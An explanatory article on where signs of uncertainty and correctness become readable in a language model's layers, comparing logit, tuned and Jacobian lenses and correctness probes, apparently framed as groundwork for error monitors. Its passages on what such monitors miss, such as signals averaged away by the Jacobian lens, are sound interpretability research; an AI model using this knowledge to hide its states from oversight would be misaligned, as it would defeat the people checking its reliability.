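# Where in a language model's layers uncertainty becomes readable, and how this varies with task difficulty

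## What is read from a layer, and what counts as uncertainty and difficulty

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Users see only what leaves the last layer. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also record the numbers that pass between layers, and they have found signs there of how sure the model is and whether its answer will be right. These signs interest people building monitors, which are systems that flag likely errors or bad behaviour, because a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one.

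It is less clear at which layer these signs of uncertainty become readable, and whether that layer changes when the task gets harder. This is partly because researchers use "uncertainty" for at least four quantities and "difficulty" for three, and a finding about one may not hold for another.

### Layers, the residual stream and the final prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Each layer then reads the vector at every position in the text and adds an update to it. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. The rest comes from a feed-forward network, which reworks what has arrived at each position and which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, associate with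 recalling facts. With h(ℓ) for the vector after layer ℓ:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it, so h(ℓ) equals the starting vector plus the sum of what the layers so far have added. The vector has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so a researcher can train the same kind of classifier on any layer. Something that layer 5 added may still be in the vector at layer 30, even if no layer in between has used it.

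After the last layer, L, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token scores highly when the vector points in the direction of its row. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

p = softmax(W · norm(h(L)))

A lens is a tool that applies this map, or a close variant of it, to an earlier vector to get a provisional prediction for that layer. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that the map's rescaling discards the vector's overall size, so different internal states can produce identical probabilities. A classifier reading the vector therefore has access to everything in the probabilities and possibly more.

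Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers often compare layers across models by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 18 of 36 both have a relative depth of 0.5. Two models may still perform different computations at the same relative depth.

### Four quantities called uncertainty

Answer commitment means that the model's top answer has stopped changing from layer to layer. Researchers measure it by decoding a provisional answer at each layer and finding the prediction depth, the layer after which the top answer stays the same. A committed answer can have less than half of the probability. For example, it may take the lead at an early layer with 30% and stay ahead through the final layer.

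Output confidence is how concentrated the final distribution is. The simplest measure is the probability of the top token. Another is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token holds all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Four options at 25% each give an entropy of 1.39 (using natural logarithms), while a split of 97, 1, 1 and 1% gives 0.17. But entropy over tokens doesn't account for meaning. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a model answering an opinion question spreads its probability over many phrasings of a single stance, so the entropy is high even though the opinion hardly varies.

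Whether an answer is correct depends on the world, or at least on an answer key. A correctness probe is a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal vectors. Some researchers count an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer, while others accept the same meaning in different words. Liang and colleagues complain that the field compares these results as if the label were the same.

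Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports when prompted for it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed each model its own answer to a multiple-choice question and had it pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Such reports can be very coarse. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) asked small models for a confidence score on arithmetic problems. The scores collapsed to two values, and the error rates for the two were indistinguishable. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the choice of measurement procedure can change whether stated confidence or output confidence looks better, even for the same answers.

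A model can be confident in a wrong answer to a question that it answers correctly in another format. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for questions that a model answers correctly every time in a plain format, then asked them again after a preamble in the voice of a child with a school project. In the plain format, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride. After the preamble, it answered hydrogen gas with a probability of 0.98, and repeated sampling kept producing answers with the same meaning. This probability is measured at the last layer, so it doesn't show whether hydrogen gas became the most likely answer at layer 12 or layer 31, or what certainty the model would have reported if prompted.

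Simhi and colleagues found that between 10% and 40% of the errors they collected, depending on the model and the measure, were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. They had selected questions the model could answer, so this range does not apply to errors in general.

### Scoring a signal

Most of the numbers in this literature are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a correct answer, above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match the actual share of correct answers. With perfect calibration, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct.

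A score can be well calibrated but poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. If a model gets 64% of questions right, assigning 0.64 to every answer is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the errors. GPT-4o's raw output probabilities ranked its answers well but were very overconfident, so Kumaran and colleagues divided the underlying scores by 4.1 before the softmax to bring the probabilities into line with accuracy. The calibrated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90. Stated confidence is often too high as well. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that forecasts a model gave a probability of 0.93 came true only 70% of the time, while a probe on layer 21 gave probabilities close to the true frequencies.

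How much information a layer adds beyond the output probabilities depends on the questions. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.64 for measures based on the output and 0.80 to 0.94 for probes on internal vectors. The model gives the misconceptions high probability, so its output probabilities are a poor guide to whether an answer is true. The difference is small on ordinary trivia, where Liang and colleagues, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached 0.908 from features that included the internal vector and 0.884 without it.

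### Readable, used, and where

A signal is readable at a layer if an outside classifier, called a probe, can recover it from the vector there. That does not show that the model uses the signal. The probe learned from labelled examples that the model never had, and it may have learned to detect something that only correlates with the property of interest. The information may also be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, as Barez and colleagues warn. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, a probe on the last layer recovered the right candidate 74% of the time on trials where the model had output the wrong one, 37 times the rate of chance.

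To show that a model uses a signal, a researcher has to change the signal and see whether behaviour changes. Kumaran and colleagues tested this in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They recorded its internal vectors on 25 questions where it strongly preferred answering to abstaining and 25 where it barely did, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction for confidence. They then added or subtracted this direction in the residual stream on 500 other questions. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the low-confidence extreme to 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme, so this signal, or something closely tied to it, does affect behaviour. Researchers can also delete a direction, but the result is harder to interpret if behaviour doesn't change, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

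A monitor can use a signal that the model itself does not use, but it needs the right label, and the experiment by Goel and colleagues shows how easily two labels can be confused. They gave models arithmetic problems of two to four steps and, in some problems, replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. At every layer they trained a linear probe to tell corrupted problems from clean ones, then checked whether the probe's score also predicted which corrupted problems would end in a wrong final answer.

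| Model | Best layer | Relative depth | AUROC: is an earlier step corrupted? | AUROC: will the corruption spoil the final answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11 of 28 | 0.39 | 0.985 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 0.47 | 0.993 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22 of 36 | 0.61 | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23 of 36 | 0.64 | 0.990 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning on | 19 of 36 | 0.53 | 0.989 | 0.50 |

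The probe detected the planted error almost perfectly but predicted wrong answers no better than chance. Anyone who called the planted error "uncertainty" would have concluded that uncertainty is clearly readable by mid-network, even though the probe could not predict when the model would be wrong.

In the same data, the answer to "where" depends on whether it means the onset layer, the first at which a readout clearly beats chance, or the best layer, where the readout scores highest. At the last token, the probe scored exactly 0.500, or chance, on the raw token vectors before the first layer. After one layer, its score was 0.38 to 0.41 higher. The onset is therefore layer 1 in every model, while the best layer lies between 39% and 64% of the way up.

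When the curve is flat near its top, the best layer can also change even though the problems are no harder. In another run of the experiment, the best layer for Qwen2.5-3B was 26 instead of 22, for a gain of 0.001 in AUROC. For Llama-3.1-8B, averaging the vectors over all tokens instead of taking the last one moved the best layer from 15 to 31, out of 32.

### Three senses of difficulty

Human difficulty is based on a school grade, an expert's rating, or the results of students who took the test. Researchers often analyze student results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)), so a student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

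Researchers measure a model's own failure rate by asking it the same question repeatedly. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) sample K answers and take the fraction that are correct as the success rate. The failure rate is one minus that fraction. They used 50 samples for small models but 5 for a larger one, so its rate on each question can take only six values. The measure also depends on what counts as success, since a model that fails a question on one attempt may succeed if only one of five attempts has to be correct.

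The number of reasoning steps is a property of the problem or of a reference solution. It is easy to control in synthetic tasks, so it suits experiments on layers.

These three orderings disagree, sometimes badly. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) applied item response theory to the benchmark results of thousands of language models, treating the models as the students, and sorted each benchmark's questions into ten bins by difficulty. The hardest bin included a third-grade science question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both missed it. An eighth-grade question on the drawbacks of river dams was in the easiest bin. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the number of steps correlated moderately with model difficulty, with a rank correlation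 of 0.49. The correlation was −0.08 on competition problems from the MATH benchmark, but Kordi and colleagues used only the top difficulty level there, and that narrow range may hide a relationship.

A step count treats every step alike, yet a chain of simple multiplications can be easier than recalling one obscure fact. Working out how many of Scotland's 220 castles are unmanned ruins, given two proportions, takes two steps, but the question is in the second-easiest bin for models. Naming the winner of an engineering award in 2010, a question from the test that Kumaran and colleagues used, takes no reasoning, but a person or model that never learned the name can only guess. People and models have also seen different material and make different mistakes, and Lugoloobi and colleagues find that difficulty for people and difficulty for models diverge further as a model reasons for longer.

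Testing the claim that harder tasks push uncertainty to later layers therefore requires choosing one signal and one sense of difficulty. A researcher then sorts the questions into easier and harder groups and scores the signal at every layer for each group separately. For answer commitment, the researcher compares prediction depth between the groups. For the other signals, the researcher checks whether the onset layer or the best layer differs between the groups, holding the readout fixed and repeating the run often enough to show how much the best layer varies by chance.

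## Turning an intermediate layer into a prediction: the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

To find the layer at which an answer settles, or at which a model becomes confident in it, researchers need a provisional prediction from every layer. They mainly use the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens to get one. All three finish with the model's own normalisation and unembedding, but they differ in what they do to the intermediate vector beforehand. In GPT-2, switching from one lens to another on the same text moves the layer at which predictions reach a given accuracy by a sixth of the network's depth.

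### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in work on GPT-2. It treats the vector after layer ℓ as if it were the final one:

logit lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ)))

The model's real output also includes the updates from the later layers:

p = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ) + updates from layers ℓ+1 to L))

The logit lens sets the updates from later layers to zero. At the last layer there are none left, so the lens returns the model's output exactly. A few layers earlier it is usually a fair approximation, and it gets worse at earlier layers.

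For a question with two possible answers, the readout has a simple geometric meaning. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write z for the normalised vector and subtract one log-probability from the other. The softmax divides both probabilities by the same constant, so the constant cancels:

log P(yes) − log P(no) = z · (w_yes − w_no)

Here w_yes and w_no are the rows of W for the two tokens. The lens therefore measures how far the vector at each layer points along one fixed direction, and the provisional answer flips when this measurement changes sign.

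This only works if layer ℓ stores "yes" along the same direction as the last layer. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that only the last layers have to line up with W, and an earlier layer can store a concept along whatever direction is useful for the next computation. To measure how much the coordinates change between layers, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, computed how the dimensions of the vector vary together at each layer of Pythia 12B, an open research model. These patterns were less alike the further apart two layers were.

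The logit lens fails on some models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. For the GPT-Neo models, nostalgebraist proposed running the intermediate vector through the model's last layer before decoding it, but this helped only partly.

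Even where the readouts look sensible, they are biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities for every token over a large body of text, did the same for the model's final probabilities, and compared the two averages using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

This measure is zero when the distributions match and grows as q gives too little probability to tokens that p favours. It was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times larger, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

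This error affects measurements of uncertainty made with the lens. If the lens gives a token too low a probability at layer 10 on every text, that token's probability will tend to rise over the later layers whatever the text contains. A plot of the rise would look like the model accumulating evidence from the text, but part of the rise would come from the lens's error shrinking in later layers.

### The tuned lens

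Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to fix these faults. It applies a trained map to the intermediate vector before decoding it:

tuned lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W · norm(A(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)))

The matrix A(ℓ) converts the coordinates of layer ℓ into those of the last layer. The constant vector b(ℓ) stands in for the average of the updates that the logit lens drops. Each layer has its own A and b.

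To fit them, the researcher freezes the model, runs it on ordinary text, and trains A and b to reduce the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution at every position. Belrose and colleagues started each map at the identity, which makes it a logit lens, and trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training never uses the correct answer, so it doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks.

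On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and had much less bias. A map trained for one layer usually works on neighbouring layers too, with slightly worse predictions. On Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, maps trained on LLaMA 13B worked about as well as maps trained on Vicuna itself.

But training a lens to match the final answer can teach it to anticipate that answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic compared lenses on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt had the answer "red", which the model could reach by first identifying the planet Mars. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onward. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". Intermediate words like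 "Mars" sometimes appeared in the tuned lens too, but ranked below guesses at the output.

The likely reason is that the tuned lens needs only clues to the answer in the vector. If texts that mention a planet's colour and Mars usually continue with "red", the trained map can learn to turn those clues into "red" before the model has done so. Its early prediction then shows that the answer was predictable from layer 38, not necessarily that the model had settled on it there. A study that relies on the tuned lens may therefore place the model's commitment to an answer too early. The logit lens can place it too late, because the answer may already be present in coordinates that the lens decodes incorrectly.

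Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix A was close to the identity. When they removed the constant b, its readouts became almost the same as the logit lens's, so its advantage over the logit lens at those depths came from adding the same vector to every input.

Belrose and colleagues, however, found the directions that most affected the tuned lens's output and deleted them from the model's own vectors. This changed the model's predictions disproportionately, so the lens does rely on features that the model uses. But a feature can matter to the final answer before the model has computed that answer, so this result doesn't rule out that the lens anticipates the answer. In a similar test on prompts that need two steps of recall, Gurnee and colleagues deleted each lens's direction for the intermediate word. Deleting the Jacobian lens's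 direction changed the output about twice as much as deleting the tuned or logit lens's.

### The two lenses compared in GPT-2

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied both lenses to GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, using 204,800 tokens of encyclopedia text. The table shows how often each lens's top token matched the next token in the text.

| Layers completed | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Difference in points |
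|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw token vectors) | 0.7% | 3.5% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 6.0 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 9.7% | 5.8 |
| 3 | 3.9% | 10.7% | 6.7 |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% | 6.6 |
| 5 | 5.9% | 12.6% | 6.7 |
| 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% | 7.6 |
| 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% | 8.2 |
| 8 | 17.0% | 24.6% | 7.6 |
| 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% | 5.4 |
| 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 2.9 |
| 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 0.0 |

The two curves have a similar shape, with slow gains at first and the fastest gains from about layer 8 to layer 10. Claims about the shape are therefore fairly safe with either lens, but claims about a particular layer depend on which lens is used. If onset means the first layer with at least 15% accuracy, it is layer 8 (relative depth 0.67) with the logit lens and layer 6 (0.50) with the tuned lens.

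It's unclear how much of the tuned lens's early lead reflects information about the particular text. If GPT-2 resembles Sonnet 4.5 in this respect, much of the six-point lead after layer 1 could come from the constant b, which pushes every readout towards tokens that are common overall.

Balogh also recorded the first layer at which the tuned lens's top token was correct. For 53% of tokens, it was never correct at any layer. It was correct at some layer for the other 47%, but after the last layer for only 39%. So for about 8% of tokens, the lens ranked the correct token first at an earlier layer, but the model's final prediction was wrong. Some of these will be chance early matches on common words, so 8% is an upper limit on how often GPT-2 identified the correct token and then replaced it with a wrong one.

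### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a lens that uses derivatives instead of training. A small change to one number in the vector at layer ℓ passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at the same position and, through attention, the final vectors at later positions. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each number in a final vector moves for a small change in each number at layer ℓ.

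A Jacobian from a single prompt mostly describes what the model was doing on that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over 1,000 prompts, all starting positions t and all positions t′ from t onward, and use the average matrix as the map:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Jacobian lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ)))

The Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens when J(ℓ) is the identity matrix. Fitting J(ℓ) takes one forward pass per prompt and one backward pass for each dimension of the vector, which is thousands of backward passes per prompt in a large model. But in Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens was better than the logit and tuned lenses at finding intermediate concepts even when it was fitted on as few as 10 prompts. Once J(ℓ) is fitted, each reading takes a single matrix multiplication.

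Published Jacobian lenses are not all computed the same way. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the released code sums over later positions, whereas the formula averages over them, and that the code skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because their vectors are atypical. They also use a refinement, the J++-lens, which sorts the vectors at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and gives more weight to the clusters that best reveal known intermediate steps. Unlike the original lens, it needs example tasks with labelled steps.

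Unlike the other two lenses, the Jacobian lens shows which words the vector would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 without writing it out while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout went from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. None of these words was about to appear in the output. The readout switched to "edly", the end of the word being copied, only in the last few layers.

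This makes the Jacobian lens better at showing intermediate steps and worse at measuring confidence in the next token. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts that each required a known intermediate concept. The Jacobian lens found the concept more reliably than the other lenses on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. Through most of the network, however, it was the worst of the three at matching the model's next-token distribution. *Silent Alarm* (2026) warns against reading the Jacobian lens's probabilities as a next-token prediction at all. If the lens spreads its probability over "nine", "seven" and "arithmetic", it is showing several active concepts, and the model may still put most of its probability on one next token.

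Averaging has its own effects. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that an average of many Jacobians need not behave like any one of them. They show that the strength with which the lens passes on a direction v is a product:

‖J v‖ = (average size of the effect) × (consistency across later positions) × (consistency across contexts)

Unlike the grammatical type of the current word, a document's topic scores well on consistency because it affects many later words in much the same way. Doubt about a particular answer might matter at only one position or have different effects in different contexts. The lens would then mostly average it away, even if a probe could find it in the same vector.

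Another limit is that the lens can only name concepts that have a single token. The idea of a prompt injection, an attack hidden in text that a model reads, shows up as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to connect. The directions that the lens picks out also explain little of the vector's variance. In Sonnet 4.5, the roughly 25 that are active at a time explain at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would explain.

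### Where the Jacobian lens is readable, and in which models

Gurnee and colleagues used several statistics to locate interpretable readouts in Sonnet 4.5 between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth. In roughly the first third of the layers, the scores across the vocabulary looked like random noise, and the top token had little to do with the top tokens at neighbouring positions. From about 38%, a few tokens scored far above the rest and tended to stay on top from one position to the next. After about 92%, the readout became a prediction of the next token. The researchers examined 25 evenly spaced layers, so each boundary could be off by about four percentage points.

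| Depth in Sonnet 4.5 | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | noise | guesses that owe their advantage to a constant | noise |
| 38–58% | mostly uninterpretable | the eventual output | intermediate concepts |
| 62–92% | intermediate concepts, increasingly clear | the eventual output | intermediate concepts |
| last few layers | next token | next token | next token |

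The noise in the first third of the layers has two possible explanations. These layers may not yet contain anything the model could put into words, or they may contain such content in a form the lens misses, since the average Jacobian has to bridge the most layers there. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know which is right.

They did find a change near the same depth without using the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's input vector with a blend of two countries' vectors. At each layer, they measured whether the resulting vector was closer to the one for the first country or the second. In early layers, its position followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it switched abruptly from one country's vector to the other's as the blend passed a threshold. But this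 experiment tests how the model interprets an ambiguous word, and an answer to a question may settle in much later layers.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was one of the outside experts Anthropic invited to comment on the work (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he reports reproducing the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and agrees that the Jacobian lens works better than the logit lens. He attributes most of the advantage to including later positions, since versions limited to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. He is less convinced by the paper's more detailed claims about structure, including the layer band, and suspects that some will not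 hold in other models. He also expects many false positives.

When Qwen processed ambiguous sentences, Nanda's team found Chinese tokens in the lens output meaning roughly "what does this mean". These tokens seemed to causally affect how the model resolved the ambiguity, though Nanda calls the evidence preliminary. The finding concerns uncertainty about what a text means rather than whether an answer is right.

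Other critics doubt that the band exists outside Anthropic's models. According to the newsletter article *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel points out that open-weight models run through Anthropic's own code show no clear division into early, middle and late layers. Gurnee and colleagues themselves say that the transition is more gradual in some models, and that sampling only some of the layers makes it look sharper than it is. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports how many suppressed tokens (content the model held back from its output) each lens found in Minerva-7B. In the first 35% of the network, the Jacobian lens found 14 and the logit lens 12, compared with 25 and 21 between 61% and 94% of the network's depth. The signal was therefore weaker in the early layers but still present. The Jacobian lens found more at every depth, but the overall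 difference was not statistically significant.

A replication attempt on GPT-2 had worse results. It used 60 prompts to compare how highly each lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict. In GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. In GPT-2 Medium, it did better at one of 23 layers, by a single rank. Fitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 didn't help. Skipping the first 32 positions of each sequence improved its early-layer rankings about twentyfold, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

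These results count less against the Jacobian lens than they seem to, because Gurnee and colleagues also found that it did worst at matching the model's next token, and because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Those two points don't explain as easily why the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, where averaging over later positions ought to help. Both GPT-2 models are tiny by current standards, and the lens may need a larger model.

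The survey by Barez and colleagues repeats the 38–92% range as an example of where the lens works best. That range comes from one model and one tool. Anyone choosing layers in a different model would need to look for such a range again, and might not find one.

### Following an answer and its entropy through the layers

A lens lets a researcher compute entropy at every layer, not just at the output. The values below are in bits (base-2 logarithms), so four equally likely options have an entropy of 2. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) uses entropy to study how models reach decisions across their layers. It also considers Rényi entropy, a family of measures with a setting that controls how much unlikely tokens count. At one extreme, only the probability of the top token matters.

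*TriLens* (2026) uses layer-by-layer entropy to detect hallucinations (fluent but false statements). It decodes the residual stream and the separate updates from attention and the feed-forward network at each layer. Each update is only part of the model's state, so *TriLens* treats the distribution decoded from it as showing which tokens the update promotes, not as a prediction.

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A 32-layer model answers a multiple-choice question. A researcher applies a lens after every eighth layer, keeps only the probabilities of the letters A to D, and rescales them to sum to one.

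| Layer | A | B | C | D | Top answer | Entropy (bits) | Log-odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | B | 1.85 | −0.29 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | A | 1.85 | 0.29 |
| 24 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | A | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| 32 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | A | 1.49 | 0.88 |

The top answer changes from B to A between layers 8 and 16 and then stays the same, so the prediction depth is 16 at this resolution. Certainty peaks at layer 24, where entropy is lowest, and is lower at the final output, so a monitor that reads only the last layer would miss the peak.

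Between layers 8 and 16 the answer changes but the entropy does not, because A and B swap probabilities and entropy depends only on how the probability is spread, not on which option holds it. The log-odds change sign. None of the columns shows whether A is correct. If the right answer is B, the model ranked it first at layer 8, then switched to A and grew more certain of that wrong answer up to layer 24.

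Rescaling to four letters also hides how much probability the lens gives those letters in total. At layer 8, they might together hold 1% of the probability or 99%, and the row would look the same. Without rescaling, entropy over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can reach 15.6 bits, and an early layer's value may mostly reflect how the lens spreads probability over irrelevant words. High entropy at an early layer can therefore mean either that the model is uncertain or that the lens cannot decode the layer. Low entropy can also mislead, as when the logit lens returns the input token in OPT-125M.

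*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) applies the same procedure to real models. It uses the tuned lens to track the probability of each answer letter through the layers, averages the curves separately for questions the model got right and wrong, and records the prediction depth. These curves depend on the choice of lens. In the example above, suppose the vector at layer 8 already contained evidence for A that the model had not yet combined. A tuned lens might rank A first at layer 8, giving a prediction depth of 8 or less, while a logit lens might not do so until layer 24. Running both would give a range for the layer at which the answer settled, and a difference between easy and hard questions would be more convincing if it appeared with both lenses.

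## Probes for correctness: how they are trained and at which layers they work

A lens shows which answer ranks highest at a layer, but not whether that answer is likely to be right. To estimate this, researchers train a correctness probe at each layer and compare the probes' scores. In most of the larger models tested, the probes predict correctness poorly in the earliest layers, improve up to about the middle of the network, and then level off. But part of a probe's score can come from the question's topic or difficulty, which a classifier could detect without using the model's internal states.

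### Training a probe

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the frozen model on a set of questions and save the residual stream vector at one token position, from every layer of interest.
2. Let the model answer, and label each vector 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.
3. At each layer, fit a classifier that predicts the label from the vector, using only some of the questions.
4. Score the classifier on the remaining questions, usually by AUROC.

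The information available to a probe depends on the token position it reads. At the last token of the prompt, the vector reflects only the question and what the model has already computed about it. After the answer, the vector also reflects the answer. *HARISSA* (2026), which uses probes to let small local models check themselves, compared the two positions on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The AUROC was 0.63 before the answer and 0.83 after it.

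The simplest classifier uses the difference of means. The researcher averages the vectors for right answers and the vectors for wrong answers, and subtracts:

w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

Here m is the midpoint between the two averages, and the score is how far the vector lies from m along the line joining the averages. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0), m is (2, 1), and a new vector (2.5, 4) scores +0.5, so it looks slightly more like a right answer. The second number has no effect because its average is the same in both groups.

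Logistic regression learns the weights instead:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. Unlike the difference of means, a probe trained this way can give less weight to dimensions that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. But it has thousands of weights, often fitted to only a few hundred examples, so researchers add a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from memorising the training questions.

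A more flexible classifier doesn't necessarily change how performance varies across layers. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) trained linear probes and small neural networks at every layer of three models on four datasets, and the layer-by-layer performance curves for the two types of classifier look nearly identical.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained Anthropic models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. This worked fairly well, but less well on new kinds of task. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on models' internal vectors to tell true statements from false ones. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Orgad and colleagues argued that models encode more about the truth than their answers reveal. More recent studies cover more models and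 test more carefully what the probes detect.

### Predicting success before the answer

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers took the vector at the end of the question, before the model began to answer, and used the difference of means. All the questions were open-ended, so lucky guesses were rare.

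One study set aside 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, to choose a layer for each model. Probes did poorly at early layers, and their performance levelled off around the midpoint. The best layer was usually between the midpoint and the end. The study then trained a probe at the best layer for each model on the remaining TriviaQA questions and tested it on trivia and other datasets.

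In the table, the text baseline is a logistic regression whose only input is a numerical summary of the question, produced by a separate OpenAI model. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 14 is the fifteenth. The last four columns are AUROCs.

| Model | Best layer | Relative depth | Trivia: probe | Trivia: text baseline | Cities: probe | GSM8K: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 of 32 | 0.47 | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.732 | 0.534 |
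| Mistral 7B | 16 of 32 | 0.53 | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.880 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 18 of 36 | 0.53 | 0.734 | 0.789 | 0.840 | 0.578 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 44 of 64 | 0.70 | 0.735 | 0.790 | 0.879 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22 of 28 | 0.82 | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.842 | 0.601 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 of 80 | 0.96 | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.880 | 0.499 |

On trivia, the text baseline beat the probe for five of the six models, and for all six with a more flexible classifier. High scores on trivia therefore don't show that the probe reads anything specific to the model.

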